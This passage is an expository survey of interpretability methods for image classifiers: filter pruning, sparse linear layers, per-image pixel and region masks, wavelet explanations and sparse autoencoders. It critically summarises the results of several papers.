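The idea comes from random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. The algorithm computes the index for every filter in a layer, removes the filter with the lowest value, and repeats this on the smaller network. It can retrain the network after each removal.

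Repeating the measurement matters because filters can substitute for one another. If two filters are identical, deleting either one may not reduce accuracy, but deleting both may reduce it a great deal. Once one is deleted, the other's index rises and the algorithm keeps it. In the companion paper, *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning* (2017), Abbasi-Asl and Yu report that removing several filters in one pass was faster but gave worse networks. But removing 102 of 256 filters one by one takes about 21,000 measurements of accuracy.

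They removed that many filters from AlexNet's second layer, stopping when accuracy had fallen from 57% to 54%, a relative loss of about 5%. The companion paper shows that this result depends on retraining. Without it, they could remove only 67 of the layer's 256 filters within the same accuracy limit.

To see which filters the algorithm had removed, Abbasi-Asl and Yu fed a million image patches through the network and displayed the nine that each filter responded to most strongly. They then sorted the 256 filters by hand into 30 groups of similar-looking filters. The algorithm tended to keep at least one filter from each group, and they conclude that it removes redundant filters. Of the first 20 filters removed from each layer, 17 in the first layer and 14 in the second responded mainly to colour rather than shape. The classes that lost the most accuracy included European fire salamanders,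 lorikeets and spiny lobsters, all of which have distinctive colours. Abbasi-Asl and Yu infer that shape often matters more than colour for recognising objects.

The evidence about redundancy is weaker than it looks, because the paper does not check how many groups would survive random pruning. A rough calculation suggests that nearly all would. The groups contain eight or nine filters on average. Removing 102 of the 256 filters at random would eliminate an entire group of eight about once in 1,900 attempts, and even a group of three only about 6% of the time. The companion paper includes random pruning, but compares only its accuracy.

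The colour result lacks a similar comparison. Neither paper reports how many filters in each layer are colour filters. If colour filters made up three quarters of the first layer, a random choice of 20 would contain 15 on average, so finding 17 would not be surprising. The losses among brightly coloured animals are better evidence because they link the missing filters to particular mistakes.

A low index can also have more than one cause. The companion paper applies the method to ResNet-50, a later network in which some layers have a parallel connection that bypasses them. Removing every filter from one such layer reduced accuracy by less than 15%, and by less than 5% after retraining, because information could still pass through the bypass. The drop in accuracy after deleting a filter measures how well the rest of the network performs without it, which is different from how much the filter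 contributes when it is present.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu also use deletion to label filters in words. Their class-based index, CARᶜ, is the drop in accuracy for a single class c when filter i is removed. It is negative for classes that the network classifies more accurately without the filter. The classes with the highest and lowest values become the filter's label. For one filter in AlexNet's fifth layer, the highest included a type of arch bridge and a soup bowl, and the lowest included mailbags and altars. The patches that activated this filter most strongly showed smooth elliptical curves. A second filter mattered most for classes with insects or birds' heads, and a third for long tools and musical instruments such as the oboe and the banjo.

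This is a useful check because the labels and patches could have disagreed: the labels come from the accuracy the network loses without the filter, and the patches from what activates it. But Abbasi-Asl and Yu show only three filters, all chosen from among the most important in the layer. The extremes of the index may also be noisy. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy by two percentage points, and chance will partly determine which of the 1,000 classes rank in the top five. The reader also still has to infer which visual feature classes such as bridge and soup bowl share.

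Abbasi-Asl and Yu grouped and described the filters themselves and did not ask anyone else to predict or explain the pruned network's behaviour. Separate tests are needed to determine whether pruning makes networks easier to understand.

### Choosing among 2,048 learned features

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry did test readers in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), and their method is close to what Lemhadri and colleagues had in mind. They kept the convolutional layers of a trained ResNet-50 and replaced only the final linear layer. This layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers, each the average of one feature map from the last convolutional layer. They fitted the new layer with the elastic net on normalised features, which avoids the scaling problem, and chose the sparsest version whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the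 best.

On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%, and each class depended on about 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048. The loss was larger on Places-10, a set of scenes such as bridges and hotel rooms, where accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%.

The reduction applies to each class separately. With 1,000 classes and at least 20 features for each, the final layer still has over 20,000 connections, and all 2,048 features may still be used for at least one class. LassoNet would remove a feature for every class at once. Wong and colleagues' version suits someone who wants to know why the network recognises quills, but it doesn't reduce the number of filters in the network.

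Wong and colleagues tested whether it is enough to keep the original layer and look at its largest weights. They restricted both layers to the ten highest-weighted features for each class, and then to all the others.

| ImageNet accuracy | All features | Top ten only | All except the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse layer | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

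The ten features that a reader would naturally examine account for nearly all of the model's accuracy in the sparse layer, but in the original layer they leave out much of what the model uses.

The main human study used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw five features that the model used for an unnamed class, along with their weights. The features appeared as synthetic images generated to activate them strongly. The worker then picked which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class, whether or not it belonged to the class. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

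Workers were right in 63.0% of tasks for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the original layer. They were still right in 57.3% of sparse-layer tasks when the correct photograph came from another class, so they were not simply guessing the object and looking for it.

Both layers draw on the same features, so the difference comes from which ones each layer relies on and how much of its decision five of them represent. The sparse layer in this study used about 39 features per class, so five are a fair sample of its evidence. Five of the dense layer's 2,048 features are not, even though Wong and colleagues excluded those with very small weights. The result shows that sparsity can make a short explanation representative of the model, but it gives less evidence about whether any single feature is easy to understand.

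A second study addressed that more directly. Wong and colleagues took pairs of classes that shared a feature and showed workers the three images from each class that activated it most. They asked whether the six images shared a pattern, what it was, and whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Workers could identify the pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer. The features themselves had not changed, so selecting for prediction had in this case also favoured features that people could name. Some of the patterns revealed worrying associations in the model, such as chain-link fences with baseball players and water with snorkels. By editing these patterns into other photographs, Wong and colleagues could make the sparse model predict those classes.

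They also found that setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet. Workers who saw the image and a picture of that feature, but no class names, agreed that the feature was present in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. In 60.1% of cases, they also thought the feature that caused the error matched the image better than the correct class's top feature. A person who sees which feature caused an error can therefore often understand why it happened, and might respond by adding training images. For maracas, Wong and colleagues suggest adding examples without red tips.

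### Useful filters and readable filters

None of these methods measures whether a person can tell what a filter responds to, so they do not favor a readable filter over an unreadable one that predicts equally well.

The Lasso penalty can favor filters that are harder to interpret. Suppose half the images in a class contain stripes, the other half contain wheels, and no image outside the class contains either. One filter gives a response of 1 to stripes, a second gives 1 to wheels, and a third gives 1 to either. A model could assign a weight of w to each of the first two filters or to the third alone. The predictions would be identical, but the penalty would be 2λw with the first two filters and λw with the third. The penalty therefore favors the third filter for any positive λ, even though its two unrelated meanings make the shorter list of filters harder to interpret.

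Selecting features by how well they predict also picks up some that reflect coincidences in the training data. *Adversarial LassoNet* points out that this happens especially when there are many candidates and few examples. The chain-link fence example shows that it also happens with filters, even in a model trained on over a million images. The documentation for Lemhadri and colleagues' software warns that its ranking of features is "very unstable across different runs" and recommends repeating the selection on random subsets of the data. Near-duplicate filters, which Abbasi-Asl and Yu found in AlexNet, are likely to make the ranking even less stable.

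Wong and colleagues encountered the difference between useful and readable features in their experiments. Synthetic images of an ordinary network's features are often hard to understand, so for the study with three photographs they used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. The features of such networks tend to look more meaningful to people, but before any selection this one classified 61.23% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74.03% for the ordinary network.

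## The case for selecting image regions one image at a time

Wong and colleagues needed a specially trained network before they could show people readable pictures of its features. People can understand a piece of a photograph without one, so some researchers prefer to keep explaining decisions through the input. They think pixel selection fails because it uses the same positions for every image and treats each pixel separately. A model that chooses whole regions for each image individually can select a dog whether it is on the left or the right of the photograph.

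Instance-wise feature selection, which chooses features separately for each image, easily handles the ring of eight pixels. If pixels 5 and 6 are bright, the model keeps those two, and if pixels 1 and 2 are bright, it keeps those instead. After a few examples, a reader would probably notice that the bright pixels in class A are always neighbours. In photographs, however, choosing pixels this way can produce selections that nobody can interpret.

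### Enough for a network, too little for a person

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the fewest pixels that a trained network needs. They call a set of pixels S sufficient if

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where f_c is the network's confidence in class c, x_S is the image with the average colour in place of every pixel outside S, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99.

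The search starts with the full image and tries masking each pixel in turn, then permanently masks the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. It repeats this until no pixels remain, which ranks them from most to least dispensable. The algorithm then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the ranking takes about 525,000 runs of the network. An ImageNet image would take about four billion. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used the network's gradient to estimate every pixel's individual effect at once, and masked 100 pixels at a time.

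On CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet18 network classified with at least 99% confidence, about 26 pixels were enough on average to keep it that confident. For the main experiment, Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, which is 51 pixels, and the last 10% in each ImageNet image. They tested the original networks on these pixels and trained new networks on these pixels alone. For comparison, they repeated both steps with randomly chosen pixels.

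| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, 5% of pixels (ResNet18) | ImageNet, 10% of pixels (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, full images | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Original network, selected pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| New network, selected pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Original network, random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| New network, random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

Four people tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. They chose the right one of ten classes 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%. People who see complete images are right roughly 94% of the time. Neither the participants nor the original networks had been trained on masked images.

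On ImageNet, the sufficient pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate's edge and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

Scattered pixels can carry this much information partly because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a small sample preserves much of a picture's colour and layout. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) randomly dropped 90% of the colour values in CIFAR-10 images. A network trained on the remainder reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for one trained on full images. A network can also combine many clues that are too weak for a person to notice. If 51 independent clues each pointed to the right one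 of two classes 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 93% of the time. Real pixels are not independent, but combining weak clues from them can still improve accuracy.

Carter and colleagues describe such signals as statistically valid, because they predict the label in new test images as well as in the training images. Poor test accuracy would reveal ordinary overfitting, but not reliance on these signals. The signals may still fail outside the benchmark, for instance if traffic lights appear against a different kind of sky.

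### When the mask gives away the answer

Accuracy on selected pixels can overstate how much those pixels reveal, because the mask also carries information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If the object is blacked out, a newly trained network can still tell which side it was on from the position of the blacked-out area. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) makes a similar point about sunglasses and obelisks, whose outlines remain visible when they are blacked out.

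This probably affects the CIFAR-10 results. A ResNet20 network reached 92.5% accuracy when it trained on full images, but 94.9% when it trained on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 had selected. That is almost exactly the ResNet18's own accuracy on those pixels. ResNet18 networks fell from 95.2% to 92.5%, ResNet20's level, when they trained on pixels that a ResNet20 had selected. The new network's accuracy matched that of the network that had chosen the pixels, which suggests that the selection passed on the first network's decisions, including its mistakes. Carter and colleagues instead take the transfer between architectures as evidence that the pixels contain generally valid signals. Random pixels can't pass on a network's decisions, because they are chosen without regard to the class. Accuracy on them is lower, but it is better evidence that scattered pixels carry real information.

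The problem can be worse when one network selects the pixels and another learns to classify images from them. Suppose that in the ring the selector shows one bright pixel for every image in class A and no pixels for class B, with all hidden pixels set to 0. The classifier can then always be right by answering "A" whenever it receives a bright pixel and "B" otherwise. The selector has done all the classifying, and nobody could tell from the one visible pixel that adjacency matters.

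Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define label leakage in a way that captures this. A selector is free of it if

p(y | x_S, the selector chose S) = p(y | x_S)

where y is the label and x_S now stands for the values of the selected features alone. In the ring, one bright pixel by itself leaves the two classes equally likely. Knowing that the selector chose to show it makes class A certain, so the selector leaks the label.

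Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove in *Hide&Seek* that leakage can arise when the two networks train together and hidden features are set to a fixed value such as zero. They instead replace each hidden feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the rest of the data, so that the classifier cannot easily detect which features are hidden. This may work less well for photographs, where randomly coloured pixels would stand out from their surroundings.

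### Keeping whole regions

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, object to selecting single pixels, even when the selection varies between images. They trained a classifier on images with an evenly spaced mask that didn't depend on the image's content. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, hiding 70% of the pixels with this mask reduced accuracy only from 94.5% to 93.9%. The mask is sparse but doesn't explain the classifier's decision. A penalty on the number of visible pixels therefore does little to make a model select the informative ones.

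Their method, P2P, hides whole regions instead. A standard algorithm first divides the image into about 100 superpixels, patches of adjacent and similar pixels. A selector network then gives each region a probability of staying visible. The classifier receives the visible regions, with everything else black. Training maximises

p(y | x_m), subject to (1/HW) Σⱼ mⱼ|Rⱼ| ≤ τ

Here mⱼ is 1 if region j stays visible and 0 if not, |Rⱼ| is the number of pixels in that region, H and W are the image's height and width, x_m is the masked image, and τ is now the largest share of the image that may remain. At the 224-by-224 resolution of the experiments, an average region has about 500 pixels, so keeping ten regions leaves about 10% of the image visible. The limit is set in pixels because a limit on the number of regions would favour large ones.

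The selector also learns which regions tend to belong together. It gives each region a short list of numbers, and regions with similar lists are more likely to be kept or removed together. This can help it keep several parts of one object.

A cluttered photograph may need more visible regions than a clear one, so P2P varies τ. During training, it draws τ at random between 5% and 100%. For a new image, it raises τ step by step until the classifier's confidence in some class reaches a threshold, which Vandenhirtz and Vogt set at 80% for ImageNet and 99% for the other datasets. One of the others, COCO-10, has 1,000 training photographs for each of ten classes, such as beds, clocks and vases.

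The table gives the main accuracies. REAL-X is an earlier method that selects individual pixels and trains its classifier on random masks first, to prevent leakage. The percentages of visible pixels are those set for the other methods, and P2P's averages were within four percentage points of them.

| Dataset | Visible pixels | Full image | Evenly spaced pixels | REAL-X | P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
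| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 90.4% | 94.5% |
| ImageNet-9 | 30% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| COCO-10 | 40% | 89.4% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 71.2% | 70.7% | 69.1% | 68.7% |

P2P loses little or no accuracy on the three smaller tasks. On ImageNet it needs about half the image and is still less accurate than the evenly spaced mask. Accuracy is not the main argument for selecting regions, since a mask that explains nothing is about as accurate.

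A better test is whether the visible regions show the object. On COCO-10, 47% of the pixels that P2P kept lay on the labelled object, compared with 25% for a random choice and 36% for COMET, the next best method. COMET was nearly as accurate as P2P, but it dims pixels instead of removing them, so the network can still use areas that people may ignore. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted COMET's masks, making the supposedly unimportant areas bright, accuracy on COCO-10 fell only from 88.4% to 88.0%.

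More than half of the pixels that P2P kept on COCO-10 lay outside the labelled object. Some of these pixels may be useful clues. Vandenhirtz and Vogt suggest that the model may use pillows to recognise beds and flowers to recognise vases. They also tested P2P on artificial images with an object pasted into an unrelated scene, where the surroundings offer no such clues. In these images, 83% of the pixels P2P kept lay on the object, which filled only 23% of the image.

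P2P has the design that Ellinson and colleagues warn about, because its selector and classifier train together and hidden regions are always black. Superpixels also tend to follow the outlines of objects, so the shape of the black area may be informative. The result for pasted objects suggests that P2P does not rely on leakage alone, since a selector that merely signalled the class could do so by selecting regions anywhere in the image. But P2P's lead over REAL-X is hard to interpret. Vandenhirtz and Vogt attribute REAL-X's weakness to a classifier that cannot adapt to the selector's masks. That restriction also protects REAL-X from leakage, so some of P2P's advantage could come from leaked information.

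Vandenhirtz and Vogt did not test whether these masks help people understand the model better. They consider the benefit hard to measure and instead show example images, including a randomly chosen set. The regions in these examples are easier to recognise than scattered pixels.

### Masks over wavelets

A region keeps everything inside its borders, including details that the network ignores. CartoonX, which Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, applies the mask to wavelets, the small wave-like patterns from which one can rebuild a photograph. It gives each wavelet coefficient a mask value sᵢ between 0 and 1 and minimises

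D(s) + λ Σᵢ sᵢ

where D(s) is the average change in the network's output when random noise replaces the masked part of each coefficient. The second term is a Lasso penalty, but CartoonX solves the problem separately for each image and leaves the network unchanged.

A few coarse wavelets can cover a large, smooth area, while sharp edges and textures need many fine ones, so using few wavelets favors blur over detail. Any detail that remains probably mattered to the network's classification, while the details lost in blurred areas made little difference. The simplified image is enough to preserve that classification. In a photograph that a network classified as "basketball", CartoonX blurred the crowd but kept the player and the basket.

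Kolek and colleagues find this particularly useful for explaining mistakes. One network labelled a picture of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the simplified image the dog looks like a baby. A picture of a dog on a leopard-patterned chair was labelled "Egyptian cat", and CartoonX kept the dog's head and parts of the chair, which together resemble a cat. These readings are plausible, but the researchers themselves chose and interpreted the examples. They also show cases where the simplified image makes no sense. On 100 random ImageNet images, CartoonX preserved the network's output with a smaller share of coefficients than the pixel-based methods needed. It took 45 seconds per image, compared with half a second for a common gradient-based method.

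A follow-up paper, *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022), criticises CartoonX for leaving blurry areas that are hard to interpret and for having no clear advantage over smooth pixel masks. Its method, ShearletX, penalises leftover brightness and uses shearlets, which are elongated wavelets that represent edges more efficiently. In a picture of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and removed most of the child. Smooth pixel masks cannot separate the child from the harp because the two overlap. Pixel masks with no smoothness requirement can create edges that were never in the picture. In one example, such a mask produced the outline of a barn that did not match the barn in the photograph.

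Wavelets let an explanation keep an object's outline and discard its texture, or remove a pattern that lies across the object. But a readable explanation of an existing network may be misleading. Carter and colleagues warn that methods that favour what people expect to see can hide a network's reliance on meaningless pixels. CartoonX finds one simplified image that is enough for the network, but scattered pixels from the same photograph might also be enough. This objection applies less to P2P because its classifier never receives the hidden regions.

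### Where the model looked and what it used

Sometimes a person only needs to know which part of an image a model relied on. Carter and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer. A mask that kept the ruler and hid the skin would reveal the problem immediately.

In other cases, knowing which region a model used does not show what it detected there. If a model recognises a taxi when only a yellow door with a company's name on it is visible, it may have used the colour, the lettering, the shape of the door or some combination, and the mask would look the same each time. To find out, someone would have to repaint the door or remove the lettering and run the model again. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, argue that moving from one pixel to the next changes only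 the position, so a map of important pixels cannot show what the model detects there. Their wavelet method measures importance separately at each scale. It found that the network used fine texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges in the same places, an elephant's trunk and ears. This narrows the possibilities, but a person still has to identify the pattern.

Explaining images one at a time also doesn't produce a description of the whole model. Ten thousand test images produce ten thousand masks, and to discover that a model uses pillows to recognise beds, a person must look through many of them, notice the pillows and then check the suspicion on new images. If the filters are readable, a list of them describes parts of the network that process every image.

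Scale is a partial exception, because fine detail can be compared across images wherever it appears. Kasmi and colleagues could therefore average their results over 1,000 ImageNet images. They found that networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images relied more on coarse scales than an ordinary network did. However, a handful of scales cannot distinguish textures such as fur and grass.

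## The case for combinations of filters as the unit

Selecting filters avoids the problem with pixels only if each filter responds to the same thing in every image, and some filters don't. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter near the end of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The filter makes the same calculation on every image, but a strong response can indicate a clock in one photograph and a cauliflower in another. As with pixels, the same entry in a list of selected filters can therefore mean different things in different images.

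Researchers call a filter polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Some examples, such as filters that respond to both cats and cars, are disputed. But if many filters are polysemantic, it may make more sense to interpret patterns of response across several filters.

### More concepts than units

A leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three concepts:

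| The image shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 5 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 5 |
| Fur | 3 | 4 |

Unit 1 responds to stripes and fur, and unit 2 responds to wheels and fur. If unit 1 has an activation of 3, the image may contain fur or faint stripes. Unit 2 helps distinguish them because it responds to fur but not to stripes. Fur might give activations of 3 and 4 in the two units, and fainter fur 1.5 and 2. The ratio stays the same, so fur always lies in the same direction on a plot of unit 1 against unit 2, which gives that direction a stable meaning that neither unit has alone.

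Selecting units would work badly here. Without unit 1, stripes would disappear and fur would look like slightly faint wheels.

Even the two units together cannot always distinguish the concepts. An image with stripes at strength 3 and wheels at strength 4 gives the responses 3 and 4, the same as fur. This ambiguity causes few problems if stripes and wheels rarely appear together. Superposition therefore depends on each image containing only a few of the possible concepts.

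### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find them from the first network's responses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the idea to research in the 1990s that broke natural images down into combinations of a few learned patterns. These patterns resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

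Let h be the list of responses in a layer. The SAE calculates

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The first line is the encoder, which turns h into a code z that usually has many more entries than the layer has units. The ReLU makes every entry zero or positive. The second line is the decoder, which computes an approximation of h from the code. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and the columns form the SAE's dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by the matching entry of z and adds up the results.

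For the two-unit layer, the dictionary could contain the directions (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for wheels and (0.6, 0.8) for fur. This encoder fits the three images in the table:

- stripes = ReLU(h₁ − 0.75h₂)
- wheels = ReLU(h₂ − 4h₁/3)
- fur = ReLU(2.5h₁ + 2.5h₂ − 12.5)

The encoder turns the responses 3 and 4 into the code 0, 0, 5. The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and gets back 3 and 4. The other two images also activate only their own entry. An image with both stripes and wheels at full strength would be reconstructed incorrectly. The encoder would turn its responses, 5 and 5, into 1.25, 0 and 12.5, and the decoder would return 8.75 and 10.

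Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the Lasso penalty, now applied to the entries of the code. Two codes reproduce the responses 3 and 4 perfectly: fur at 5, or stripes at 3 and wheels at 4. The penalty is 5λ for the fur code and 7λ for the other, so the code with one active entry has the lower loss. As with the scale of filters, the directions need a fixed length for the penalty to work. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the K largest entries.

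The penalty doesn't always separate concepts. If stripes and wheels always appeared together at strength 5, the penalty would be about 7.1λ for one entry halfway between their directions, compared with 10λ for two separate entries. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists such merging among the known failures of SAEs, along with the splitting of a single concept across several entries.

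In a convolutional network, h usually contains every filter's response at one position, and the same SAE runs at all positions. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applies an SAE to the last convolutional stage of ConvNeXt, a recent network. Each image gives a 7-by-7 grid of positions, so the SAE receives 49 lists of 768 responses. The SAE's dictionary has 8,192 entries.

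This is activation sparsity, meaning that only a few dictionary entries are meant to be active at a given position. The network keeps all 768 filters, and the dictionary has more than ten times as many entries. An SAE therefore doesn't do what Lemhadri and colleagues wanted from filter selection, and it doesn't give engineers a smaller network. This kind of sparsity is closer to choosing regions image by image, except that a dictionary entry has the same definition in every image. If its meaning is also stable, a person needs to work it out only once.

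### Early results on convolutional networks

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for directions more interpretable than single units. They studied a 256-unit early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Their interpretability index is the average similarity, measured by another network, between the five images that most strongly activate a unit or direction. This similarity measure predicted human choices from an earlier experiment moderately well for early layers and less well for later ones.

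The best directions came from K-means, a simple method that sorts the responses into groups and takes the centre of each group. These directions scored higher than single units, even with 256 of each. They averaged −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. Klindt and colleagues also ran an automated test of predicting which of two new images activates a unit or direction more. K-means directions again did better than units, with the largest advantage when the test compared images by colour and a smaller one when it compared them by class.

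A gap between units and directions also appeared in untrained networks. Grouping similar responses tends to bring similar images together even without training, so some of the improvement may come from the images and the grouping. The result supports looking beyond single units, but it is weaker evidence that training stored concepts in superposition.

Earlier researchers had found units in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, that respond to curves at particular orientations, but some orientations had no unit. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers and tested the entries with artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some entries matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at several of the missing orientations, and someone who examined only single units would have missed them.

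One unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented it mainly with three entries, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the shared entry weakened and the other two grew stronger. This suggests that the shared entry was a fault of the SAE rather than a concept in the network. It also means that whoever sets the penalty partly decides which concepts appear.

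Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without a systematic comparison. The examples are stronger because Gorton looked at images across the whole range of an entry's activation. Looking only at the images that activate a unit or entry most strongly can make it seem more consistent than it is.

### Newer comparisons with single units

Most of the larger studies since then use vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers and exchange information between patches. A unit is one number in that list. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, so SAEs may improve less on filters than on transformer units.

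In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) worked with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. A unit's MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity between images, weighted toward those that activate the unit strongly. To check the score, they showed online workers pairs of image sets and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. In 1,000 questions, with three answers each, the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement ranged from 56% for pairs with similar scores to 94% for pairs with very different scores.

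When the dictionary had only as many entries as the layer had units, about 90% of the entries still scored higher than the original units, so dictionary size does not fully explain the higher scores. But the score may favour SAEs because their entries are zero for most images. A transformer unit has some value for nearly all images, so its average includes many pairs of unrelated images.

Klotz and colleagues add to this doubt. They averaged the score over whole SAEs and found that the average hardly distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one or from random activations. They acknowledge that the score's inventors designed it for individual entries.

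Kim and colleagues had people rate 640 sets of images per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Each set represented either an SAE entry or a single unit, and the raters didn't know which. The researchers and a separate group of 16 non-experts both rated the entries significantly higher in every layer. This is the best evidence so far that entries are easier to interpret than single units, though it comes from transformers.

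In the same paper, Kim and colleagues compared how well small selections of units or entries account for a decision. They kept the most important ones in each layer, replaced the rest with their median values and measured how much of the network's preference for the correct class remained. They averaged the result over selections of different sizes.

| Network | Single units | SAE entries |
|---|---|---|
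| ViT, trained on labelled images | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

A short list of entries thus represents these networks far better than an equally short list of units, much as Wong and colleagues' sparse layer made ten features representative. But some items on the list may be error terms, which stand for whatever the SAE failed to reproduce and help preserve the decision without explaining it.

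### Comparing entries with human concepts

An entry can be easier to interpret than a unit without corresponding to anything a person would name. Klotz and colleagues tested this with photographs that people had labelled for features such as a bird's breast pattern. They matched entries to labels, then used an image generator to change one feature at a time, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. If an entry represents spots, it should activate when they are added.

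Matched entries in trained SAEs responded to edited images in the expected direction, while the score was near zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Groups of up to three entries matched the labels better than single entries did, so even an SAE may spread a concept over several units. In TopK SAEs trained on bird photographs, the match with labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary offers more chances to find an entry that merely correlates with a label.

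*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a description of an entry predicts where it responds. One model captioned small patches of the images. A language model then described the entry from captions and activations, and used that description to predict the entry's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The study trained three types of SAE on each combination of three networks and three datasets, and the table averages the nine results for each type.

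| Type of SAE | Entries active | Lowest share of variation reproduced | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on entries | 50% | 93% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit, which adds entries one at a time | 0.8% | 89% | 0.35 |

All three types reproduced the network's responses well, but none of the 27 SAEs scored above 0.44. The sparsest type did best, but the middle one did far worse than the densest, so having fewer active entries doesn't by itself make the entries easier to describe. The first type was hardly sparse, with half its entries active.

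The scores may understate what a person could see, because a caption leaves out much of a patch. In a small check with 16 people and two entries, human and automated scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the MonoSemanticity score and their own ranked the interpretability of SAEs differently. Neither they nor Klotz and colleagues ran the same tests on single units, so their results show how far SAEs fall short of human concepts but do not show that filters would do better.

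### Explaining the network through a second model

An SAE is a separate model from the network that makes the decision, so if its decoder does not reproduce the layer exactly, the network may be using something that the SAE's entries leave out. Pach and colleagues' SAE reproduced only 31.3% of the variation in CLIP's responses when it kept one entry per image, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50. The sparser codes had higher interpretability scores, so the clearer entries gave a less complete account of CLIP's responses.

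The size of the loss varies. Sharma's SAE reproduced 99.8% of the variation, and researchers can check how the loss affects the network's output by running the network on the reconstructed responses. Hesse and colleagues avoid the approximation by splitting polysemantic units inside the network. They trace which units in the previous layer contribute to the clock response and which to the cauliflower response, then build one new unit for each. Connections used for both would count twice, so a third unit subtracts the duplicate, which keeps the network's output the same.

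Across all the split units, each new unit responded to its own concept at 114% or 125% of the original strength and slightly negatively to the other concept. So far the method handles two concepts at a time and relies on class labels to find them. It can separate clocks from cauliflowers but would not discover an unlabelled curve detector spread over many units.

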